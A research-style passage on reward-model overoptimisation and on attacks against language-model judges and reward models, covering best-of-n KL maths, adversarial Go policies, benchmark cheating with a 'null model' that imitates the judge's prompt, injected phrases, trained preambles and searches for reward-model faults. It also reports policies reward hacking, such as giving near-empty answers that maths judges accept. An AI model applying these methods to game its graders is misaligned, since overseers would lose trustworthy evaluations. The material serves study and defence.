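For best-of-n this distance follows from $n$ alone. Rank all possible responses by the reward model's score, and let $u$ be the share of responses that a given one beats. Picking the best of $n$ multiplies that response's probability by $nu^{n-1}$. With $n=16$, a response at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and a middling one about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the responses picked. The average of $\ln u$ for the best of $n$ is $-1/n$, so

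$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n+(n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For best-of-16 this gives $\ln 16-15/16$, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and $d$ is about 1.35.

With the initial policy's average set to zero, the gold score $R$ followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

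The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ is how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trial and error, so the best evidence for them is that the best-of-n curve, which they settled on using data up to $n=1{,}000$, correctly predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve is probably wrong near the start, where its slope would be infinite.

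### Finding the peak

The best-of-n curve is a parabola in $d$. Its slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which reaches zero at

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

Beyond $d^*$ the reward model still prefers each new pick to the last, while the gold score falls. It is back to zero at $2d^*$, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. With the made-up values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the curve looks like this:

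| Responses sampled, $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With best-of-$n$ sampling, 16 samples get 90% of the possible gain, and losing the entire gain takes tens of millions of samples, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

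Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since every step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The second curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a gold score of $\beta d^*$. Reinforcement learning peaked at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, and its peak gold score was somewhat higher. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much two different methods have optimised.

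Why does the gold score fall at all? Suppose the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for high scores would then select partly for noise, and only a fraction of each gain would be real:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise had half the variance of the gold score, two thirds of every gain in the reward model's score would also appear in the gold score. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the reward model's, but it would never fall. It did eventually fall, so this noise can't be the whole explanation, and Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to the shift in what the policy writes. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer ones are better, which can be true of everything the labellers saw but not of the very long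 responses that optimisation eventually produces.

### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about constant as the reward model grew, while $\beta$ fell smoothly. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect on where the gold score peaks, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to $d=4.5$ and raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

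More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size made surprisingly little difference to how soon or how much the policy exploited the reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was about the same. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about policies hundreds of times larger.

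More awkwardly for current practice, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, whatever the coefficient. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have done, and it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

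They could not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it on a larger version of the same design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their theory treats optimisation as picking from a pile of responses whose gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ such responses lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, so it can't identify anything better than the best of those. A policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ faces a similar ceiling, and the gain $\Delta$ over the initial policy obeys both:

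$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt.

The experiment used from 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a line in $\ln M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The first two fits were statistically distinguishable only for the larger reward models. Returns diminish quickly under either fit. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by about 40% and justify about 6 more nats of divergence. The trend held when label noise flipped a third of the preferences. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored responses rather than training a policy, and they leave human preferences for future work.

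### The argument that helpers will stay exploitable

On Gao's curves, a reward model's errors are manageable if optimisation stops at the peak. Gleave and colleagues (2023), at the AI safety research nonprofit FAR AI, were more pessimistic about these errors in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish a main model, which acts in the world, from the helper models that train or check it, which include reward models and judges.

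They based their argument on past attacks. As far as they knew, no machine learning system doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced one. They accepted that greater ability often improves robustness, as pretraining does for image classifiers, but argued that it does not guarantee it. They gave a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone solves it later, and a 35% chance that no one ever does, and they labelled these figures as guesses.

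If helpers stay exploitable, the risk depends on whether the main model will exploit them. Finding adversarial examples takes little sophistication, and plain gradient descent can do it. Reinforcement learning also encourages exploitation, because fooling the helper raises the reward. Gleave and colleagues therefore rate the risk as high both for training on a learned reward model and for schemes in which AI systems help people supervise work too hard for them to judge alone. They rate it lower for imitation learning, where the model copies demonstrations and there is no score to inflate, though the model then gets little better than its demonstrators. Tools that only test a finished model are also less exposed, but they still face some optimisation pressure if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes.

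They prefer to design training schemes that tolerate vulnerable helper models. They think many researchers are already trying to make these models robust and have made only modest progress.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

Work on the game of Go had just weakened the hope that more capable systems would also be more robust. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it as a hard target because it plays far better than any human and learned by playing against itself, which ought to expose weaknesses.

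The adversary started from random weights and repeatedly played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. This resembles training a policy against a fixed reward model, with a win in place of a high score.

Wang and colleagues trained a first adversary against the Go program KataGo, using 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They then added a rule that prevented this and trained a new adversary, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary won by capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo failed to recognise was in danger. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without look-ahead.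 It still won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, at which KataGo plays well beyond the level of the best humans. Even with 10 million positions per move, the unpatched KataGo lost 72% of games.

Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. Human experts learned the ring strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already begun using hand-made ring positions as the starting point for a small share of training games. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But when it searched 512 positions per move, it lost 91% of games to a new adversary that used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. A May 2024 version with more of this training also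 lost 56% of games to a variant of the ring attack with a larger ring, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues built their own defence by alternating attack and retraining for nine rounds. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds but lost to a new one in 81% of games when searching 512 positions per move. That adversary had used less than 5% of the defender's compute. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a quite different design, did not remove the weakness either. Retraining made attacks require more compute when the program searched deeply. But the new rings differed from the old ones in ways a human player would hardly notice, and the program had to learn each variant afresh.

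A Go program is easier to defend than a reward model in one important respect, because the rules decide every game and so give each adversarial game a correct label, which a reward model's counterexamples lack. But the Go evidence also overstates the danger to a reward model. A weak Go player can beat KataGo only through KataGo's mistakes, while a policy can also earn reward by writing better responses, as it did early in Gao's runs.

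### Objections from the discussion

Commenters on the FAR AI post questioned whether training needs a robust reward model. One argued that the reward model only has to be right about the responses the policy is currently writing. Developers can optimise a little, collect fresh human comparisons of the new responses, update the reward model and repeat. If the policy has found a response that fools the reward model, people will see it in the next batch and mark it down, unless it fools them too. On this view, a fragile reward model only means buying more labels, and larger models seemed to need fewer.

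Gao and colleagues had worked out what such rounds might be worth. Split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout and that distances add up. The gold score is then

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)+\beta d\ln k.$$

Four rounds add about $1.39\,\beta d$ to what a single round would give. The formula also puts the peak $k$ times further out. The peak can't keep moving out indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues, who did not test the result, say it must break down for large $k$. Still, the calculation supports the commenter, because frequent feedback delays overoptimisation even though no single reward model becomes more robust.

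One of the post's authors partly accepted this picture but disagreed about how many labels would be needed, arguing that the number could grow exponentially if each correction fixes only the case at hand. The later Go results are a fair illustration of that concern. The author also expected training to need more labels once it has to teach a model new abilities rather than bring out existing ones, and noted that developers collect as little fresh human data as they can.

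The author also considered the KL penalty as a safeguard, and allowed that robustness may be unnecessary if the usual penalty is enough. But a tight penalty ties the policy to the abilities and faults of the model it started from, while a loose one still allows the policy to reach counterexamples. Gao's runs suggest that the penalty determines where on the curve optimisation stops, which helps only if the developer knows roughly where the peak is.

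Both sides agreed that the reward model's remaining flaws are harmless if its feedback has trained the policy to behave well, because only the policy is released. They differed over what happens when it hasn't. The commenter expected reward-model errors to produce visibly poor output early on, which companies have strong commercial reasons to fix. The author worried that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while might instil a tendency that later corrections teach the model to hide. As a precaution, the author suggested a slower procedure: train the policy, have people judge the result, update the reward model, then return the policy to its earlier checkpoint and train it again, so that the final version never earns reward for the exploit. The crux of the exchange seems to me to be whether such tendencies persist, and neither side had experimental evidence on that.

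Another suggestion was to do without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 method, trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The author guessed that this would make the problem implicit rather than remove it, and proposed checking with Gao's method. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran that kind of check on this family of methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for length did not cure the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

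### Several reward models at once

Amodei and colleagues had suggested combining several rewards, by averaging them or taking the lowest, and had warned that some bad behaviour might fool them all. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this with ensembles, groups of reward models that score the same response. They compared the plain average with two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score in the group. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation starts from the average and subtracts a charge for disagreement:

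$$R(x,y)=\bar R(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[R_i(x,y)\big],$$

where $\bar R$ is the average, $R_i$ is the score from reward model $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge.

Suppose five reward models each give an honest answer 2 points. Four of them give a worthless answer 1 point, and the fifth mistakenly gives it 9. The worthless answer wins on average score, 2.6 to 2, but loses under the worst-case rule, 1 to 2. It also loses under the uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda=0.1$, because its variance of 10.24 lowers its score to about 1.6. The worst-case rule works as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. If all five mistakenly give the worthless answer 9, the variance is zero and no rule helps.

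Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished responses. A policy optimised against one reward model did not improve when scored by another trained on the same data, so much of what it had learned was specific to the first model. Ensembles reduced this problem, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs with different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning differed. But several kinds of reward hacking persisted even with the better ensembles, because all the members made similar errors.

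The pattern makes sense if each score is the gold score plus an error $b$ shared by the whole group and an error specific to that model, with variance $v$. Averaging $k$ models cuts the variance of the second error to $v/k$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of this result, in which the policy converges as the ensemble does, but to the policy that suits the average reward, including its bias. Image classifiers had already shown the same weakness when attacks on twelve networks at once still fooled their average prediction. When the models in an ensemble disagree, testers can use the disagreement to look for counterexamples.

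### Overoptimisation and deliberate search

A policy in Gao's experiment gains nothing from writing badly. Two responses with a reward of 3 are equally good for it, even if one has a gold score of 3 and the other of −3. A tester looking for counterexamples wants only the second, and so maximises something closer to the difference,

$$R(x,y)-R_{\text{gold}}(x,y).$$

The tester can also try responses that no policy would write, so a search can quickly find counterexamples even when the reward model would have worked throughout a normal training run. The search's success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how soon training against the model would go wrong.

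Ordinary optimisation can still reach the same counterexamples. If the policy writes a worthless response once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model scores it above everything else, best-of-16 will pick it on 1.6% of prompts and best-of-1,000 on 63%. Best-of-$n$ can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was, but reinforcement learning has no such cap, because each reward makes the response more frequent in the next batch.

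Gao's curves plot averages over many prompts, so a falling gold score could mean a mild failure, in which every answer has grown a bit too long, or a worse one, in which a few prompts now get rubbish. Stopping optimisation earlier limits the damage in both cases, but someone has to read the responses to know which pattern to label and train against.

Gao and colleagues also left out policies that actively manipulate the reward model, because they thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do it. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. Policies in 2026 are far more capable, and a smooth curve fitted early in a run does not rule out a sudden drop later.

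## Language-model judges manipulated on benchmarks

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and on several popular benchmarks another language model judges the answers. On leaderboards that rely on human votes, a new model may wait weeks or months for enough of them. A high rank on a public leaderboard is good publicity, which gives outsiders a reason to search for inputs that fool the judge. Researchers have therefore tested how high a rank cheating could achieve.

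### Instructions and answers in one prompt

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, prints the judge's prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions. The prompt asks the judge to be impartial, to ignore the length and order of the answers, and to give its verdict in a fixed format. The question and the answers go into the same prompt. The probability of a verdict $v$ is therefore

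$$p(v \mid c \,\|\, q \,\|\, o),$$

where $c$ is the instructions, $q$ the question, $o$ the response, and $\|$ joins texts end to end. The judge receives one sequence of tokens. Headings and quotation marks show where the response starts and stops, but they are tokens too, and a response can contain its own. Whoever writes $o$ writes part of the judge's prompt.

The popular benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 puts its instructions and the answers to be graded in the same message. Its judge therefore doesn't benefit from chat formats that can separate an operator's instructions from a user's message. A reward model also reads the question and response together, but it has no written instructions to override, so an attacker can exploit only the model's learned preferences.

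### Four words added to a summary

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it was added to. Their main judge was FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model that rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. They built the phrase one word at a time, each time trying every word in an English word list and keeping the one that most raised the average score on 40 summaries.

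Adding a four-word phrase to summaries of new articles raised their average score from 3.73 to 4.74. Among the 16 summaries of each article, a summary with the phrase added moved from an average rank of 8.50 to 1.03. On a second dataset, of replies in conversations, the average score rose from 2.93 with no added words to 3.61 with one word, 4.12 with two, 4.42 with three and 4.63 with four.

The same judge was much harder to fool when it compared two texts. Raina and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position:

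$$p_{ij}=\tfrac12\big[F(x_i,x_j)+1-F(x_j,x_i)\big],$$

where $F$ is the probability that the judge picks the text shown first. A four-word phrase found for this format raised the attacked summary's chance of winning from 50.0% to only 51.3%. In the worst of their four tests it reached 57.1%.

One possible reason that comparison is harder to attack than absolute scoring is that the phrase has to do opposite things in the two orders, making the judge more likely to pick the first text in one and less likely in the other. Raina and colleagues tested this by always showing the attacked text in the same position and repeating the search. The new phrases worked only slightly better, if at all, so the two orders explain little of the difference. Comparison may also be harder to attack because the phrase must make its text beat whatever the other text is, while under absolute scoring it only has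 to produce an unfamiliar input that the judge happens to rate highly. They did not test that explanation. Comparison also takes more calls to the judge. Scoring 16 texts takes 16 calls, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 240.

The phrases transferred unevenly to other judges. The phrase meant to raise scores for a summary's overall quality increased Llama-2-7B's average score from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered the scores from GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. On conversations, the first three words of the phrase raised GPT-3.5's average from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth lowered it to 2.36. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases may fit the original judge too closely.

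One defence tested was to filter texts by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. On test sets in which half the texts contained an attack phrase, the best perplexity filters had F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.82. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attacks caught. Flagging every text would give 0.67, so the filters at the low end were hardly useful. UniEval, a scorer fine-tuned to rate summaries, was more resistant to attack, and most of the phrases found against it lowered its scores.

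### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboard

Pairwise comparison lost its advantage against a different kind of attack. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own answers.

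Zheng and colleagues first tried persuasive texts containing self-praise or instructions on which answer to choose, but these won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote an answer for the null model that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge treated a fake comparison inside the answer as the real one. This answer worked whether the judge saw it first or second, and it won 76.8% of the time after AlpacaEval's correction for length.

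A random search for a prefix raised this to 86.5%. The search changed a few tokens at a time and kept the changes that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. It used only ten public instructions from another dataset, so the null model needed no access to the benchmark's questions. Similar answers worked on two other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the GPT-4 judge does | Null model | Best verified model before October 2024 |
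|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compares with a reference answer | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Compares with a reference answer | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Scores from 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval introduced a length correction because its judge favours long answers, and the correction partly compensates short ones. It raised the null model's win rate, which was 76.9% without the correction.

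A judge's agreement with people did not reveal that it could be manipulated this way. On ordinary answers, GPT-4 matched the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than a single annotator did, and the open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct matched them 68.8% of the time. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, the imitation had a win rate of 0.4% by itself and 95.1% with a searched prefix. Zheng and colleagues think the imitation may have failed by itself because the Llama models follow instructions less well than GPT-4. If so, a judge that follows instructions better is also easier to mislead with fake instructions.

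Two defences failed. The first was to keep the real prompt secret and publish only paraphrases. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge, a prefix found by searching against four paraphrases still won 92.1% of comparisons under the original prompt. The second was a perplexity filter set to pass all of GPT-4's ordinary answers, which also passed the 76.8% answer.

Zheng and colleagues submitted the null model to AlpacaEval's public leaderboard. In the discussion *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (xszheng2020, 2024), the maintainer first doubted that such an entry belonged on the leaderboard, then accepted it as a warning to users. The maintainer asked for the word "adversarial" in its name and for a file containing its constant answer. Nobody in the thread proposed changing the judge or its prompt. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the leaderboard was last updated in December 2024, with the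 null model still on top, and the software gained an optional newer judge in August 2025. Arena-Hard-Auto changed more, although SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* does not connect the changes to the null model. It lists 750 new prompts, newer judges from OpenAI and Google, and a control for style in version 2.0.

### Higher scores for answers that are no better

A person can easily spot a constant answer, but the method in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* produces answers that look normal. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write preambles, extra instructions placed before each question, and left the model that answers the questions unchanged. The judge, Cohere's Command R+, scored the answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the preambles, and those scores were the preamble writer's reward.

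The table compares the method with five older tricks on MT-Bench. One small model, Command R7B, wrote all the answers. GPT-4o-mini was not used in training. The last column gives the share of answers that people labelled as attacked when they knew what to look for.

| Change | Score from Command R+ | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Labelled as attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 6.40 | 12% |
| Answer made longer | 7.31 | 5.61 | 49% |
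| Claim that most people rate it highly | 7.32 | 6.25 | 100% |
| Invented book citation | 7.40 | 5.92 | 96% |
| Phrase from Raina and colleagues | 7.41 | 6.06 | 97% |
| Answer shown with a polished version | 7.61 | 6.39 | 95% |
| Trained preamble | 7.93 | 6.71 | 14% |

The preambles also raised the scores given by GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Preambles trained for stronger answering models helped less, adding 0.35 points for Command R and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark the preamble writer had not been trained for, scores rose by 3.5 points out of 100 with the original judge and 1.2 with GPT-4.

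People who did not know which answers came from the preambles rated them about the same as the ordinary ones, at 6.24 on average against 6.22. The judge's scores rose most for maths and reasoning answers, even though the judge had reference answers to check them against and their accuracy fell from 45.9% to 44.2%. Alazraki and colleagues noticed that the new answers set out their reasoning in separate paragraphs under clear headings, and suggest that this layout alone may have raised the scores.

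This finding shows that the single stream of tokens can't explain every manipulation. A judge with a perfect barrier between its instructions and the graded text would still have to read the answer, and could give it too much credit for neat headings. The preference for headings resembles image classifiers' reliance on brittle patterns, since tidy work is probably better on average.

### Other routes into the judge

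Al Masoud and colleagues sort known attacks on judges by when they happen. Some corrupt the judge before anyone uses it. In one experiment they cite, altering 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. In another, small edits to a rubric cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9% while its performance on the usual benchmark stayed about the same. Independent evaluators rated the harmful rubrics higher than the originals, and models trained on the resulting preferences inherited the bias.

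Most attacks come through the text to be graded. Prompt injection hides instructions to the judge in that text. In one experiment, the best hand-written injections succeeded about 40% of the time, while a method that tuned the hidden text using the judge's gradients succeeded 89 to 99% of the time on four open models. Text tuned on one of these, Llama-3-8B, also worked on GPT-4 in 79% of cases. In another set of tests, committees of seven different models offered the best protection, cutting the success rate to 10 to 19%.

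Attackers can also exploit tokenisation. A judge reads tokens rather than letters, so inserting a symbol into a word can split it into pieces that the model no longer recognises, although a person can still read the word easily. Inserting emojis into harmful text reduced safety judges' detection of it by an average of 12%. One judge's detection rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5% when the emojis were combined with another attack. Emojis also carry meaning, and cheerful ones made the text look more harmless than hostile ones did.

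*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on a range of judges and found no model family that resisted every attack. Al Masoud and colleagues report that, in the same study, rewording the judge's prompt could shift its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Attacks also worked better on translation and similar text tasks than on maths and logic. A judge's robustness figure therefore applies only to the model, prompt and kind of task tested.

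Most of the judges in these tests date from 2023 to 2025, so the attacks' success rates may not hold for the models of late 2026. More capable judges have not been consistently harder to fool. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted ordinary injections better than small open models did, but the imitated prompt fooled GPT-4 and mostly failed against Llama-3. Benchmark makers are still adopting language-model judges. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena replaced a set of rules for detecting failed computer commands with a language-model judge in October 2026, because the rules had flagged correct tests and missed hidden errors.

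### A long search collects the judge's mistakes

A search can exploit a judge's errors without anyone intending it. Safety researchers attack language models with prompts designed to get harmful responses, and often use a judge to decide whether a response counts as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human labellers checked 6,642 responses that one such judge had flagged as harmful. They found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, even though they counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply but gave instructions that wouldn't work.

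Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, makes random changes to the spelling of a request and samples up to 10,000 responses, counting the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. Suppose each response has a probability $t$ of being harmful and flagged, and a probability $f$ of being harmless and flagged. If the samples are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one flag})=1-(1-t-f)^N,\qquad P(\text{first flag is right})=\frac{t}{t+f}.$$

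The first probability grows with $N$ and the second does not. If a model never produces a harmful response and the judge wrongly flags one response in 5,000, a search of 10,000 responses has an 86% chance of being counted as a success. Multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that were actually harmful moved best-of-N from first place to last in one comparison.

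They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request rather than stopping at the first, though someone still has to check which are harmful. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, at least one of five flagged responses will be harmful 71% of the time, and at least one of ten 92% of the time.

Using more judges did not solve the problem. Four other safety judges scored close to chance on a balanced subset of the responses, and on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. The subset is unusually hard because it contains only responses that the first judge had flagged, so the result does not show that safety judges perform near chance on ordinary text. It also does not show how much harmful text the first judge missed, because no unflagged responses were labelled.

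### Which weaknesses a policy could reach

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick unprompted and gets a higher reward when it does. Language models already produce headings, extra length and confident claims. The best evidence that training can find what a judge rewards is the preamble study, in which reinforcement learning on a judge's score found a rewarded style without any instruction to look for one. A policy that writes the answer itself could learn the same style more directly. The KL penalty would do little to prevent this. Alazraki and colleagues found that a perplexity filter missed 90% of their answers, and text that has high probability under one language model usually incurs only a small penalty based on another's probabilities. Policies have already learned to give the near-empty answers that some maths judges accept, and one trained against a judge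 of open-ended writing later scored well on Arena-Hard.

Odd phrases like those of Raina and colleagues are harder for a model to find in training, but it could find them one word at a time, because each added word usually raised the score. Suppose the reference model gives each of the four words a probability of one in a million. The model would almost never write all four by chance, but a run as large as that of *DeepSeek-R1*, with 5.3 million responses, could be expected to produce the first word about five times. Adding the whole phrase to every response would increase the KL divergence by about 55 nats. With the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty would be 2.2 points, more than the one point the phrase added to the scores of summaries. With the 0.001 used for *DeepSeek-R1*, it would be less than 0.06 points.

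A policy that only writes responses cannot poison training data or alter rubrics. It is also very unlikely to produce injections tuned with the judge's gradients, since it has no access to those gradients. It is less clear whether a policy would find the response that imitates the judge's prompt. That response ran to about 200 tokens, and the simpler texts that Zheng and colleagues tried first earned almost nothing, so a policy would get little reward for partial progress toward it. Their random search also used the judge's exact probabilities, while a policy often receives only the verdict. But AlpacaEval's prompt and the winning answer have both been public since 2024, and a model pretrained on them would be far more likely to write something similar than one that had to invent it.

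## Reward models searched for failures by reinforcement learning

Alazraki and colleagues trained a preamble writer only to raise a judge's score, and the training happened to expose a weakness in the judge. Testers can also use reinforcement learning to search for weaknesses directly, by training a language model whose reward is highest when a reward model makes a mistake. They don't have to guess beforehand what the mistake will look like.

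A response with a high score may simply be good, so it is hard to tell which high scores are the reward model's mistakes. Having people check the many thousands of responses that a search produces would be slow and expensive. In April 2025, Bukharin and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology released Adv-RM, a method that uses a second reward model as the check. Zhang, Huo and colleagues introduced a method called TOMPA in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (April 2026). TOMPA needs no check because it garbles every response so badly that the response is clearly bad.

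### How Adv-RM defines a mistake

Adv-RM needs a target, the reward model under attack, and a second reward model. Call their scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simplest search would maximise the gap between the two scores. But the gap can also be large when both models score a response highly and differ only over how highly. Bukharin and colleagues therefore gave the second score more weight and trained the searching policy on

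$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 8, 10 or 12. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score the target gives the initial policy's responses to prompt $x$. The penalty $C$ is meant to ensure that any response below the threshold gets a lower reward than any response above it.

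With $\lambda=10$, two responses with the same gap of 3 can earn different rewards. A response that scores 4 with the target and 1 with the second model earns $4-10=-6$, while one that scores 1 and −2 earns $1+20=21$. The weight therefore steers the search toward responses that the second model scores as bad. Without the threshold, a response that both models score as bad could also earn a high reward. For example, scores of −2 and −3 would earn 28. In a test on small reward models, Adv-RM succeeded 92.9% of the time. Equal weights cut that to 16.4%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

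The searching policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It learned by RLOO, a relative of GRPO that also compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues saved what the policy wrote during training and kept a response only if it passed two conditions:

$$R_1(x,y)>T(x)\quad\text{and}\quad Z\big(R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\big)>1.96.$$

Here $Z$ is the number of standard deviations above the average for the initial policy's responses. If those values follow a normal distribution, about one ordinary response in forty meets the second condition. Without this filter, the success rate in the same test was 73.3%.

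### A different fault in each reward model

Adv-RM first targeted small reward models in a replication of Gao's synthetic setup, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It found a counterexample for every test prompt, even under the stricter definition, which requires a gold score far below average.

The harder targets were three large reward models from 2024, all among the best on RewardBench, a static benchmark. Four people compared 50 pairs of responses for each method, without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the target scored one response higher and the people preferred the other. The table compares Adv-RM with two alternatives: a policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained for too long on the target's score, and a program that swaps words for synonyms.

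| Target | Adv-RM | Overoptimised policy | Synonym swaps | Fault that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 20% | 20% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 13% | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% | 18% | High scores for text without punctuation |

With so few pairs, the standard errors on the 83% and the 79% are between five and six points, so the difference between them is too small to conclude that the larger Nemotron model was more robust. The attacks also didn't require a large policy, since one with 8 billion parameters found faults in a reward model more than forty times its size.

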